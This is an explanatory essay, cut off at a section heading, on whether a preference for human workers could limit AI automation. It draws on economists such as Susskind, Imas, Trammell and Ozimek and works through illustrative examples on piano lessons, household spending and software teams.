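# Does a Preference for Dealing with People Limit What AI Can Replace at Work?

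## What it would mean for a preference to limit automation

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Economists have mostly explained why people still have jobs after two centuries of automation by pointing to what machines cannot do. David Autor and colleagues, for instance, argued in 2003 that machines could take over routine tasks, which a worker can write out as rules, but would struggle with tasks that rest on judgment nobody can write out. Software now diagnoses many medical conditions as accurately as doctors do, although diagnosis had seemed to require that kind of judgment. It often does so by comparing a photograph with thousands of earlier ones, without imitating a doctor's judgment. Other apparent limits on what machines can do have also shifted, and artificial intelligence (AI) continues to shift them.

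People's preferences can also limit automation. Even if a machine can do a job as well as a person for less money, customers or the people who would work alongside it may still want a person. The economist Daniel Susskind calls this a preference limit. Chess is the usual example. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and no human player today comes close to the best programs. Yet chess is more popular now than it has been for decades, and the crowds follow games between people.

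Economists disagree about whether limits of this sort can keep large numbers of people in paid work. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they are answering different questions.

### Why work might remain when machines do everything better

Susskind starts from an extreme case in which machines do every economically useful task more productively than any person can. He argues that people might still have work because of comparative advantage, preference or morality.

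The idea of comparative advantage comes from the theory of trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than other producers would by spending time on it. Susskind asks readers to imagine that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still leave the knitting to other people, since each hour of it would cost him an hour of a footballer's income.

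Noah Smith, an economics blogger, gives a numerical example of the same idea in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour, while a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. If the machine does the engineering and the human sees patients, the total is $2,200. If they swap, the total is $1,000 plus whatever a doctor can produce as an engineer, which is presumably not much. So it makes sense for the human to see the patients, even though the machine is five times better at it.

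Smith's argument works only if something, probably computing power, limits the supply of AI without also limiting people. If machines and people compete for the same land and energy, people could be displaced as horses were. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they were still displaced once the land used for their stables was worth more for other purposes.

Comparative advantage also guarantees people a task without guaranteeing a decent wage for it. If the best other use of the computing power in Smith's example were worth only $100, an hour of machine doctoring would cost about $100, and a human doctor who does a fifth as much good in an hour could charge roughly $20. The research group Epoch AI points out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food, because anyone can "create" a job by accepting low enough pay. It put the chance of wages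 falling below subsistence within twenty years at about one in three, while noting that people might live on dividends or welfare instead.

A limit on automation is moral when people think a human ought to do the task, whatever they would personally prefer. Examples are passing a prison sentence and pulling the trigger of a weapon. Susskind admits that preferring a person and thinking it ought to be a person are hard to tell apart in practice. They can still conflict, since a defendant might prefer a machine judge, expecting it to be lenient, yet believe that no machine should judge anyone.

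### Three grounds for preferring a person

The idea that a preference could limit automation rests on the observation that people care about how a task is done as well as the result. Susskind divides their reasons for caring into three kinds, which he calls aesthetic, achievement and empathy reasons.

Aesthetic reasons for preferring human work are easiest to see in art. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling and also the fact that a man painted it. A listener to the slow movement of Mahler's Fifth Symphony may wonder at what the composer felt for his wife, Alma, for whom he wrote it. A machine could produce music just as lovely, but it would not have been written for someone the composer loved. On a smaller scale, the same taste leads people to buy hand-brewed coffee and hand-tailored suits.

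Achievement reasons explain why people watch human chess. They like to see others push against the limits of what people can do, so a race between two robots does not replace a race between two athletes. After his defeat, Kasparov wondered whether anyone would sponsor or watch human chess again, and he put his hopes in "centaur" chess, where a player and a computer form a team. For a while such teams could beat a computer playing alone. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, after a day of training against itself, played a hundred games against the best existing program without losing. It is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything, but people still watch human players.

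Reasons based on empathy are harder to assess. Susskind separates understanding another person's emotional state from feeling it. Machines are already good at understanding emotions, in many cases better than people. He sees no progress on feeling them, and expects none unless someone builds a machine that is in some sense conscious. So if a dying person wants somebody to share their suffering, and not only to manage it well, a machine cannot do that.

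Susskind does not extend this protection to every job that involves dealing with people. He thinks many doctors, lawyers and teachers who call the personal touch essential to their work mistake the way they have always solved a problem for what the client wanted. Shoppers who once dealt with a friendly cashier took to automated checkouts because they just wanted to pay for their shopping. Tax software replaced many conversations with accountants in the same way.

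### Intrinsic and instrumental preference

Whether a buyer's preference for a human cashier limits automation depends on why the buyer wants a person. The preference is instrumental if the buyer wants a person because people currently do the job better or more reliably, and intrinsic if the buyer values dealing with a person for its own sake.

Two patients might both insist on a human doctor for different reasons. Anna believes that doctors miss fewer tumours than software does. If good evidence shows that the software misses fewer, that reason no longer holds and she ought to switch. Ben wants to hear bad news from someone who is also going to die one day, so the software's accuracy is irrelevant to his preference. Better machines can eliminate a preference like Anna's, which is a judgment about quality, but not one like Ben's, since no improvement makes a machine human.

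In practice the two motives are mixed, and people may not know which one explains their choice. Researchers can separate them by holding the result fixed and checking whether the preference remains. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the marketing scholar Stefano Puntoni took this approach in a study of tattoos. People preferred a human tattooist even when guaranteed that the robot's work would be identical. Puntoni attributes this to a desire for something unique, which matters when people buy for symbolic reasons but matters little, or even makes a product less appealing, when they buy something to use.

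Economists normally assume that nobody wants labour for its own sake, as Brian Albrecht (2026) explains in *You are not a horse*. A restaurant hires waiters because it needs someone or something to take orders and calm customers. An intrinsic preference for human labour is an exception, because the labour is part of the product. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch, uses "human-intrinsic" to describe goods that lose part of their value if no human provides them. His standard example is a concert, since employing human performers is part of what it means to put one on. The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy where buyers pay partly for human involvement.

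Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, contrasted human workers with horses in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Horses were an input, and people cared only about the ploughing or the journey. He acknowledges that his argument fails if humans turn out to be like horses in this respect. He also thinks that performers are a misleading model for relational jobs. A more typical one would be that of a doctor whose paperwork all goes to machines, but whose patients will pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. To find such jobs, Imas proposes asking buyers what they would pay for a service produced entirely by machines, and what they would pay if a person still did one of the tasks. Hardly anyone has collected such data.

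An intrinsic preference for dealing with people can persist as machines improve, but it won't necessarily. Such a preference varies in strength, and Susskind doubts that many people would insist on a human at any cost. He adds that tastes can change.

### What the preference has to be worth

Suppose a person charges $60 for a piano lesson and a machine charges $10 for one that the buyer thinks is equally good. She will choose the person only if she values the person's involvement, in itself, at $50 or more. The human premium is the extra amount a buyer will pay, or the quality she will give up, to have a person do the work. For her to choose the person, the premium must at least equal the gap in price plus the value she places on any gap in quality in the machine's favour.

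If the machine improves until its lesson, apart from the value she places on a person's involvement, is worth $20 more to her than the human one, she has to value that involvement at $70 to stay with her teacher. If she values it at $60, she leaves, although she likes human teachers exactly as much as before. A cheaper machine is a fairly small threat in this example, because the price can fall only from $10 to nothing. Quality has no such limit, and it could keep widening the gap for as long as the machines improve.

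The price of human lessons can also change. If machines displace workers elsewhere and some of them start teaching piano, the going rate may drop to $30. The premium needed then falls to $20 if the machine's lesson is equally good, or to $40 against the improved machine.

Buyers differ, so employment depends on how many of them value a human enough to pay for one. In an invented example, a town has 300 people who value a human teacher at $40 or more, including 200 at $50 or more and 80 at $70 or more. Each pupil buys one lesson.

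| Situation | Person's price | Machine's price | Extra value of machine's result | Premium needed | Lessons from people | Teachers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal results | $60 | $10 | $0 | $50 | 200 | $12,000 |
| Better machine | $60 | $10 | $20 | $70 | 80 | $4,800 |
| Better machine, lower wages | $30 | $10 | $20 | $40 | 300 | $9,000 |

By the last row, people give more lessons than at the start but at half the rate, so they earn a quarter less in total. The preference has kept them in work, but at low pay.

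It is disputed whether wages in such jobs would fall, and one well-known mechanism, Baumol's cost disease, pushes them up. Services whose productivity does not rise tend to become relatively more expensive as the rest of the economy grows more productive. William Baumol described this as a general feature of growing economies in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol’s Cost Disease* retells the example that he and William Bowen made famous, a string quartet, which needs the same four players for the same length of time as in Beethoven's day. The quartet must still pay modern wages, or its players will leave for better jobs.

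Higher fees benefit the musicians but raise the premium their audience must be willing to pay if its preference is to limit automation. The upward pressure on fees depends partly on other employers competing for the cellist. If machines fill those other jobs, the cellist's pay depends on how much the audience is willing to spend.

That in turn depends on how rich the audience is. Income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 10 per cent rise in income brings 15 per cent more spending, so the good takes a growing share of the budget. Economists call goods with an elasticity above one luxuries, and Macmillan's *Other Demand Elasticities* gives second homes and international travel as examples. If a person's involvement is a luxury, the pupil who would pay a $50 premium today will pay more when she is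 richer, and her premium might keep pace with improvements in the machine.

### Jobs, numbers, pay and the labour share

"Will people still have work?" can mean at least four things: whether some human jobs survive, how many people they employ, how well they pay, or how much of the economy's income goes to workers. Professional chess has survived but employs very few people. The number of piano teachers in the table held up, but their rate fell by half. Susskind argues that some tasks would remain for people even in the extreme case, but also thinks that demand for human work could shrink a lot. *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026) describes a gradual withering, as machines displace people from more tasks and create less new demand for them in the tasks that are left.

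The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, which includes machines, buildings, land and company shares. It can move separately from jobs and pay. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in American businesses outside farming received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Yet over the preceding year hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation, and hours worked rose 0.2 per cent.

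Workers' total income can rise even as their share of the economy falls sharply. If an economy quadruples in size while the labour share halves, workers receive twice as much in total. Trammell compares human workers in a world full of robots to Italians in the world economy. Italians earn more than they would if nobody else existed, but the rest of the world still collects far more income. He also describes the reverse case, where a few star entertainers earn enough to keep the labour share fairly high while typical wages shrink as a fraction of the economy.

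Albrecht uses the labour share to argue against the claim that people will become as redundant as horses. Suppose AI does all the work in 85 per cent of the economy, and the remaining 15 per cent of spending goes to things like elder care and live performance, where human labour accounts for at least 30 per cent. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. He wants to show only that the share would stay well above zero. Whether anyone could live on it depends on growth. The Bureau puts the labour share at 53 per cent now, so if it fell to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to be nearly twelve times its present size for workers to receive as much in total.

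People hold four positions on whether this preference limits automation, and they often talk past one another because they have different quantities in mind. Imas expects spending and employment to move towards human services as AI makes standardised goods cheap and households richer, though he allows that labour's share of income may fall. Others argue that people want human colleagues because pursuing a goal with others is part of what they value in work. Bieber and Unruh (2025) examine the alternative, "artificial colleagues", which are AI agents that can make plans and act on them. The software engineer Fernando Borretti argues in *Our Servants Will Do That For Us* (2026) that buyers want the result quickly and cheaply, and would often rather not deal with a person. Trammell grants that the preference may last but expects labour's share to fall towards zero anyway, because machines will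 keep supplying new things to spend money on.

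## The case that richer societies buy more from people

Imas expects spending and jobs to move towards human services, and he bases this on the history of farming. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do today, yet Americans eat more now. Machines made food cheap, and because people can only eat so much, they spent a smaller share of their income on it as they grew richer. Workers moved into factories and later into services. Imas thinks AI could do to most products what farm machinery did to food, and that workers would then move again.

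### How cheap goods could create work for people

Imas calls a product a commodity if its value lies in the product itself, regardless of who made it. Before industrialisation, people knew the weaver who made their shirt and the baker who made their bread, and they bought partly on that person's reputation. Factories broke crafts into standard steps, so buyers stopped seeing the workers and owners could easily replace them. Karl Marx thought this was the worst thing about capitalism, while Imas thinks it also produced enormous wealth. AI could complete the process by making products that involve no human work.

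Suppose AI does this for most commodities, which Imas calls a big "if". Prices fall, so households are in effect richer. They already have enough shirts, so they spend the gain on things like better restaurants or a more attentive doctor rather than on a little more of everything. If they want a human to provide these things, businesses will have to hire humans.

Economists call this an income effect, because people buy different things when they are richer. Baumol's cost disease adds a price effect. When human services become more expensive and people don't cut back much, they spend a larger share of their budgets on them. Imas thinks the rising cost of schools and hospitals, usually seen as a problem, would help keep people employed in an automated economy because the extra money would pay for workers. But he relies mainly on the income effect. Even if productivity rose equally fast in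 every industry, he would expect human services to grow, as long as richer households wanted more of them.

### What drove earlier shifts between sectors

Imas builds on the work of Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, who study why economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services. In many older models, growing richer changes the mix of people's spending less and less as incomes rise. Comin and colleagues use a model in which the change can continue however rich people become. Applied to Imas's two kinds of product, their central equation is:

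log(H ÷ M) = (1 − σ) × log P + (1 − σ) × e × log C + a constant

H is the share of spending that goes to human services, and M is the share that goes to machine-made goods. P is the price of human services relative to machine-made goods, and C is total consumption, adjusted for prices. e measures how much more strongly demand for human services responds to rising incomes than demand for machine-made goods does. σ (sigma) measures how readily buyers switch between the two when their relative price changes. If σ is below one, buyers switch so little that a rise in the relative price of human services increases their share of spending. This is the price effect. The term containing C is the income effect. If e is positive, this effect keeps shifting spending towards human services as people get richer, even if prices never change.

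In a June 2020 draft, Comin and colleagues estimated these numbers for agriculture, manufacturing and services, using the spending of American households between 1999 and 2010 and data on 39 countries since the Second World War. When total spending rose by 1 per cent, the average American household in their sample spent 0.37 per cent more on food eaten at home, 0.83 per cent more on manufactured goods and 1.20 per cent more on services, which makes services a luxury. Their basic estimate of σ was 0.26, and the income term for services relative to manufacturing was 0.65. With those values, if prices don't change, quadrupling C nearly doubles spending on services relative to manufactured goods. Estimates were similar for households above and below the median income, so there was no sign that the effect fades as people get richer.

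Imas cites a finding by Comin and colleagues that income effects account for over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors. That figure comes from their July 2019 working paper. They give "over 73%" in the 2020 draft, "over 80%" in a summary on a co-author's website, and only "the bulk" in the abstract of the published article. The 73 per cent refers to the shift between manufacturing and services, and the figure for the shift out of agriculture is 98 per cent. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, price effects alone accounted for 36 per cent of the shift towards services.

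These percentages divide up only the changes that the model predicts, and it predicts services less well than farming. For employment in services relative to manufacturing, the variance of its predictions was 57 per cent of the variance in the real data, compared with 97 per cent for agriculture. The economist Timo Boppart, applying a different model of demand to American data, found that price and income effects mattered about equally. Even so, income seems to account for about half of the change or more, which is enough for Imas's argument.

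The finding applies less clearly to human services in particular. In the household data, services include housing, utilities and television subscriptions as well as health care and restaurant meals. A richer family that rents a bigger flat spends more on services without wanting to deal with anyone. For most of the period, people also had to do most service work because no machine could. Imas acknowledges that technical obstacles kept such sectors hard to automate in the past, but he expects customers' preferences to do so in future. The growth of services therefore shows that richer people want more medicine and meals out, but not that they would refuse them from a machine.

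The estimate of σ may not apply to the choice between human and AI services either. Food, manufactured goods and services are poor substitutes for one another, since a loaf of bread can't replace a haircut. But a human tutor and an AI tutor may be close substitutes for many pupils. If σ is above one for that pair, human tutors receive a smaller share of spending as Baumol's cost disease raises their relative price.

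### A household with four times the income

Suppose a household spends all of its $60,000 income, 10 per cent of it on human services at $30 an hour. Its income then quadruples, and the share it spends on human services doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Share spent on human services | 10% | 20% |
| Spending on human services | $6,000 | $48,000 |
| Spending on everything else | $54,000 | $192,000 |
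| Hours bought if the price stays at $30 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Hours bought if the price rises to $120 | 200 | 400 |

The household spends eight times as much on human services. If the hourly price rises as fast as the household's income, it buys only twice as many hours. If the price doesn't rise, it buys 1,600 hours a year, or about 31 a week, and may not have time to use them all. Imas accepts that time limits this kind of demand. Some services avoid the problem by giving each customer several workers at once, as expensive restaurants do.

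The share doubles like this only if human services have an income elasticity of 1.5. Comin and colleagues found an elasticity of 1.20 for American services. At that level, the share would rise only from 10 to about 13 per cent, and the household would have to become 32 times as rich to double it. They also estimate that the elasticity falls as services take up more of the budget. In 2000, it was 1.29 in Tanzania and 1.04 in the Netherlands.

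So the example works only if human services are much more of a luxury than services in general. They may be, because the general category includes things like electricity bills. Imas points to a 2022 survey of American household spending. The richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was wider for dining out, entertainment and education. He also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer households spend relatively more on labour-intensive products. But school fees may buy a good reputation or useful classmates as well as a teacher's attention. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas says that economists don't have the data on consumer demand that they would need.

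### Why human work might be a luxury

Imas argues that people would want more human work as they get richer because they partly want what others can't have. He takes this idea from the French theorist René Girard, who called it mimetic desire, and finds similar ideas in Hobbes and Rousseau. His modern example is the critic Dave Hickey's remark that nobody buys an Armani suit to keep warm. A person can have enough food, but someone who wants to be ahead of others always has a reason to want more. Imas infers that demand for exclusive things should keep growing with income, and that human work suits that demand because people can't produce unlimited copies of it.

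He and the economist Kristóf Madarász built a model in which a person wants something more if other people want it and can't have it. They tested the idea in an experiment, where participants would pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a randomly chosen group of people would be unable to get it. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't show off, and because the exclusion was random, it was not a sign of quality. In another experiment, which measured demand at a range of prices, exclusion nearly doubled the median amount people would pay.

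This experiment did not compare human work with machine work. A fully automated factory can also limit a watch to ten copies, and the buyers will know that everyone else has missed out. So Imas needs a further reason to think that exclusivity favours human work over machine work.

He finds one in an experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid real money for physical art prints. The researchers varied how much AI involvement they described and whether the print was the only copy or, as Imas told Patel, one of 500. Being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to an AI-made one. Imas thinks people see AI work as something that could always be reproduced, however few copies the seller promises.

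Imas described the result differently to Patel, saying that the number of copies made "no difference" to the AI print. If the 21 per cent is right, AI work can also benefit from being exclusive, though less than half as much as human work. Both percentages show how much more people value a print when it is the only copy. The human premium is instead the gap in value between a human print and an AI print with the same number of copies. Imas told Patel that people valued a single human-made print much more than a single AI one, but he didn't give a figure.

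Neither experiment, as Imas describes it, tested whether richer people care more about exclusivity. He infers that they do from his view that the desire for exclusivity is hard to satisfy. The claim matters to him because he has argued elsewhere that AI could make an economy shrink. If machines do most of the work and wages collapse, the owners of the machines may already have all they want, while displaced workers can't afford much. A desire that owners can't easily satisfy would keep them spending, and if they want human services, some of that money would reach workers.

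### From art prints to nurses and accountants

Imas applies his argument to teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, trainers, clergy and guides as well as artists. He thinks their attention, warmth or presence is part of what people pay for. But people's reasons for wanting a human nurse may be quite different from their reasons for wanting a rare print.

Exclusivity probably does little to explain why patients might want a human nurse. Few would value their nurse more because the next ward had none. They more likely want someone to understand how they feel. Imas gave Patel this kind of reason when he spoke of an intrinsic preference for empathy and connection. He suggested that a print loses value in an edition of 500 because the buyer no longer feels connected to the artist. A nurse's attention is scarce in a similar way, since a nurse sitting with one patient can't sit with another.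 But a bid for a print doesn't show what a patient would pay for that attention if a machine could do the rest of the nurse's work.

The argument is even weaker for accountants. Puntoni's tattoo study suggested that wanting something unique matters little when people buy for practical reasons. Most people just want their tax return to be correct.

Imas can reply with his example of the doctor who keeps only the conversation with the patient. An accountant might likewise keep only the explanation of the tax bill. Both occupations could survive this way and still employ far fewer people. Suppose four doctors each spend ten hours a week with patients and thirty on work that machines then take over. One doctor can now provide the forty hours with patients that all four used to provide. If patients become richer and want twice as many hours, as in the household example with the higher price, the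 practice needs two doctors. It needs all four only if patients want four times as many hours.

### How many jobs, and what share of income

Imas says that education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services together employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He takes this as a sign that the relational sector could remain a large part of the economy.

The number includes people hired for reasons other than being human. Patients rarely meet hospital billing clerks, and hotel guests rarely meet the people who wash their sheets. Other workers deal with customers all day but have their jobs mainly because no machine can do them yet. A nursing home needs someone who can safely lift and wash its residents. If a robot could do this, only some families would still insist on a person.

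Estimates of how many jobs depend on the preference vary widely with the assumptions. If 60 per cent of the 50 million jobs involve dealing with customers, and half of those customers would pay enough extra to keep a person, 15 million jobs depend on it. If 40 per cent of the jobs involve customers and a quarter of those customers would pay, the number is 5 million. These proportions are invented, because researchers have hardly any data on which jobs are relational. The sector might also grow as people get richer. But the current total of 50 million jobs isn't enough to tell how many would remain if machines could do the work.

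Imas accepts that labour's share may fall, and that much of the income from growth may go to land, energy and computing power. His prediction is for rich countries, and he is less optimistic about developing ones, many of which have built their economies on making commodities for richer countries.

But he also claims that demand for relational work will keep labour's share substantial. A shift in spending towards human services isn't enough to ensure this, because those services also use machines. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of the price of human services before the household in the example gets richer, and 20 per cent afterwards, because machines have taken over most of the tasks. The amount the household spends on those workers' wages rises from $3,600 to $9,600, but its share of the household's spending falls from 6 to 4 per cent, even though the share of spending that goes to human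 services has doubled.

The decline of handmade goods is another difficulty for Imas. Most people now buy machine-made shirts and chairs, although they are much richer than their ancestors who bought handmade ones. Imas replies that industrial goods replaced handmade ones because they met basic needs at a fraction of the cost when most households had little to spare. Once basic goods are cheap enough, he expects people to spend more on human work again, and he notes that very rich people already buy handmade clothes and hand-prepared food. Trammell objects that people may keep spending the extra money on new machine-made products, as he thinks they have in the past.

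### Ozimek's human touch and the case for a wage subsidy

Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, makes a related argument in EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. He begins with jobs that have survived even though machines could do them, such as playing the piano in a hotel bar, and concludes that customers value what he calls the human touch. He expects richer people to want more of it, for example by eating in restaurants with more attentive staff and hiring more personal trainers.

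Ozimek says the human touch appears to be a normal good, meaning that people buy more of it as their income rises, though he admits that evidence is hard to come by. This is a weaker claim than Imas's, since any good with an income elasticity above zero is normal. If the elasticity of human services were 0.5, the household whose income quadrupled would double its spending on them, from $6,000 to $12,000, but their share of its budget would fall from 10 to 5 per cent. Work for people could grow, but much more slowly than the rest of the economy.

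Ozimek also accepts that customers' preference for a person won't save every job. Recorded sound, for example, ended the work that silent films had given cinema musicians. If AI is good enough, some workers may be unable to earn the lowest wage they would accept. He therefore wants the government to redistribute some of the gains from AI, to help people who lose out and let more of them pay for human services. He thinks growth from AI would provide the money, and calls distributing it "a political challenge, not a policy or economic challenge". But politics could still prevent redistribution, and much of the demand he predicts depends on ordinary people sharing in the gains.

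Ozimek's preferred policy, which he has proposed with his colleague Ben Glasner, is a wage subsidy. Suppose a machine gives a singing lesson for $2. A pupil thinks a human's lesson is equally good, but she would pay up to $10 more to have a human teacher, or $12 in total. If the teacher won't work for less than $18, they can't agree on a price. If the government adds $8, both can benefit from a price between $10 and $12, which gives the teacher between $18 and $20. Ozimek prefers this to relying only on cash payments because he believes work matters for people's well-being, and cash payments may make them less willing to work.

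A wage subsidy works best if customers are already willing to pay a good part of the wage. In the example, a $6 subsidy is enough to make the lesson possible. If the machine improves until its lesson is worth $8 more to the pupil than the teacher's, she will pay the teacher only $4, and the government has to add $14, more than twice as much.

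## The case that people want to pursue goals with other people: software and the professions

Imas and Ozimek both start from what customers want, but others argue from what workers want. They think engineers, lawyers and architects value colleagues for more than their output, and so will still want human colleagues when AI agents can do the work better. Software is a good place to test this because agents have advanced further there than in most professions and few laws reserve the work for people.

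### From teamwork to jobs in four steps

Writing code takes up less of a developer's week than outsiders tend to assume. In AI as Normal Technology's *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that put the share at 9 to 61 per cent, depending on the study. Meetings and debugging fill much of the rest. If AI agents do the coding, deciding what to build becomes a larger part of the job, and people usually decide that together. An engineer at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, expected staff to "spend more time finding consensus" while AI did more of the implementation.

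Second, people value partners who have a stake in the outcome. Working Theorys' essay *The Relationship Is the Job* argues this using the example of start-ups. It grants that one founder with enough AI could build a billion-dollar business, but says this would be lonely: "No one dreams of winning in a vacuum." A cofounder shares the burden, spots what the other person missed and laughs at bad jokes. The essay calls this relational labour, and says it is part of the work of assistants, creative producers and chiefs of staff, as well as of therapists and teachers.

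The third step is that an agent cannot be such a partner. The philosopher Juri Viehoff argues for this in *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA. He imagines an engineer whose company gradually replaces her co-workers with agents. Nobody suffers, since her colleagues retire or move to other jobs in the firm, and she keeps her pay, her security and tasks she enjoys. Viehoff thinks she has still lost what he calls productive solidarity, the relation between people who make something they all value and who see each other's contributions as essential. A researcher working alone can have pleasure, excellence and self-respect, but not this. An agent has no needs or intentions, so it cannot recognise her efforts or share in her success.

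The last step in the argument is that people will therefore keep paying for human colleagues, but Viehoff doesn't take it. In his example the company replaces the co-workers anyway, and he concludes that any legitimate plan for the future of work must protect cooperation. He would have little reason to say this if employers were going to protect it on their own. Working Theorys does predict that the human teammate will become one of the most valuable roles. But the author admits in a footnote that it is hard to see how a market would price such a relationship, because employers have always bought it together with manual and intellectual work.

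So the argument is fairly persuasive about what people would lose, and much less so about who would pay to keep it.

### Setting a goal and sharing one

This argument is different from the claim that AI will always need people to tell it what to aim for. The computer scientist David Bau makes that claim in *The Art of Wanting* (Bau, 2026). He thinks the work of the future will be "wanting": understanding what a choice implies, specifying it precisely, and recognising whether the result is what one had in mind. He says AI may become extremely good at predicting people's goals, but it has no authority to decide what matters because it has no "skin in the game" and, unlike people, doesn't live with the consequences of its choices.

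Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, replied that he wasn't sure his own wanting was anything so elaborate. Bau had compared AI to a plant growing towards the sun, and Jones said he was such a plant himself. He suspected that a much simpler process could produce the same behaviour. Bau answered that his point was about having something to lose and didn't depend on rich inner experience.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical version of this argument. They describe software work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that the team has checked and will answer for. AI has shrunk the middle layer. They expect the outer layers to remain substantial, because whenever a team can delegate a decision to AI, its competitors can too, so its advantage has to come from higher-level decisions. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator,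 who controls the machine while it does the lifting.

The conditions that Bau, Narayanan and Kapoor lay down don't require anyone to like having colleagues. A woman who runs a software business alone, sets its goals, answers for its failures and hands everything else to AI agents meets all of them. She is also the kind of person Working Theorys pities. Even if Jones is right that AI can set goals perfectly well, people might still want to share their goals with another person.

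The two claims also differ in how many jobs they would protect. Bau's own example is the Jacquard loom of the early 1800s, which wove patterns from punched cards. It eliminated the job of the assistant who had raised and lowered the threads by hand, and within a few decades steam-powered looms replaced the skilled weaver as well. Pattern designers, who decided what the cloth should look like, remained a small and celebrated profession. Supervising AI agents may take more people than pattern design did. Narayanan and Kapoor report that this work leaves the developer Simon Willison mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. But those jobs would exist because agents need supervision, so they are not evidence that a preference for dealing with people limits what AI can replace.

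### Becker's theory and the price of a fifth engineer

In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), the economist Gary Becker analysed markets in which some people dislike dealing with a particular group. An employer with this dislike acts as if a worker paid w cost w × (1 + d), where d measures how strong the preference is. Becker wrote mainly about racial prejudice, which is morally nothing like wanting human company, but his method also works for preferences in favour of a group, which he called nepotism. An employer who likes having people around acts as if each one cost w × (1 − d).

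Whether a taste for dealing with people survives competition depends on who has it. An employer with the taste pays for it out of profit, so a rival without it has lower costs, can charge less and tends to grow at that employer's expense. If customers have the taste and pay for it themselves, a firm that indulges them loses nothing, and a rival gains no advantage by ignoring them. Co-workers' taste can survive only if they accept wages low enough to cover its whole cost.

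Suppose a team of four software engineers, each earning $200,000 a year, has enough work for a fifth. AI agents could do that work equally well for $20,000 a year. Each of the four would give up $5,000 a year to have another human colleague.

| Team | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Five engineers on $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Four engineers who each give up $5,000, and a fifth on $200,000 | $980,000 |
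| Four engineers on $200,000, and agents | $820,000 |
| Four engineers who each give up $5,000, and a fifth on $40,000 | $820,000 |

Together the four cover $20,000 of the fifth engineer's $200,000 salary. The company would still spend $160,000 a year more than a rival that used agents. To close the gap, each of the four would have to give up $45,000, more than a fifth of their pay. Otherwise the fifth engineer would have to accept $40,000, so the preference can keep her in work, but at a fifth of what the job pays now.

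If she is better than the agents at something and her work is worth $160,000 a year more than theirs, her colleagues' $20,000 is just enough for the company to break even by hiring her. So co-workers' preferences matter mainly when a person is already close to being worth her salary.

The $5,000 figure is invented, and some engineers would surely pay more. Someone might give up $40,000 a year to avoid working entirely alone. But a second companion is probably worth less to her than the first, and a tenth may be worth nothing, so this preference could stop teams from shrinking to one person without keeping them at ten. A company could also satisfy it more cheaply than by hiring a fifth engineer, by having the existing four work together for an hour a week. An engineer on $200,000 who works 2,000 hours a year costs about $100 an hour, so fifty weeks of this would cost $20,000, the same amount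 the four together would have paid towards a fifth colleague.

### Owners who want a partner

An owner can spend her own profits on a partner, much as she might spend them on a nicer office. For example, a consultant who would earn $500,000 a year working with agents alone might pay someone $150,000 to run the business with her, even though the agents could do everything he does. She would be happy with the remaining $350,000.

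Becker's theory seems to predict that competition will drive her out, but the economist Matthew Goldberg argued in 1982 that it need not if the owner's taste is in favour of a group. Counting her enjoyment, the business is worth at least $500,000 a year to her. A buyer who didn't share her taste would value it at no more than that, so nobody can profit by buying her out. But if rivals run by agents cut their prices until almost no profit is left, she has to pay her partner out of savings.

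Some owners will be in that comfortable position, and the collaboration argument is probably strongest for them, but it doesn't protect many jobs. If a hundred engineers work in ten firms, and each firm's owner keeps one partner for company while agents do everything else, only the ten owners and their ten partners are left. Shareholders in a large software company never meet its engineers, so they get no companionship from paying for human teams.

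Survey data also suggest that more developers are working without partners. In *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that the share of respondents who said they worked in an organisation of one rose from 4 to 10 per cent in a year, although the share who were freelance or self-employed hardly changed. The company suggests that some people couldn't find a job and that others are using agents to run a viable business alone. Only the second explanation would count against the idea that people insist on partners. Part of the rise may also come from a change in who answered the survey.

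Owners who do keep their staff often give a different reason. Dan Shipper, who runs Every, a company that makes heavy use of agents, says in *After automation* that there is more work for people than ever, because AI makes ordinary expertise cheap and so raises demand for whatever experts can add to it. This preference for people is instrumental and lasts as long as the experts can add something.

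### Clients who hire an adviser for the relationship

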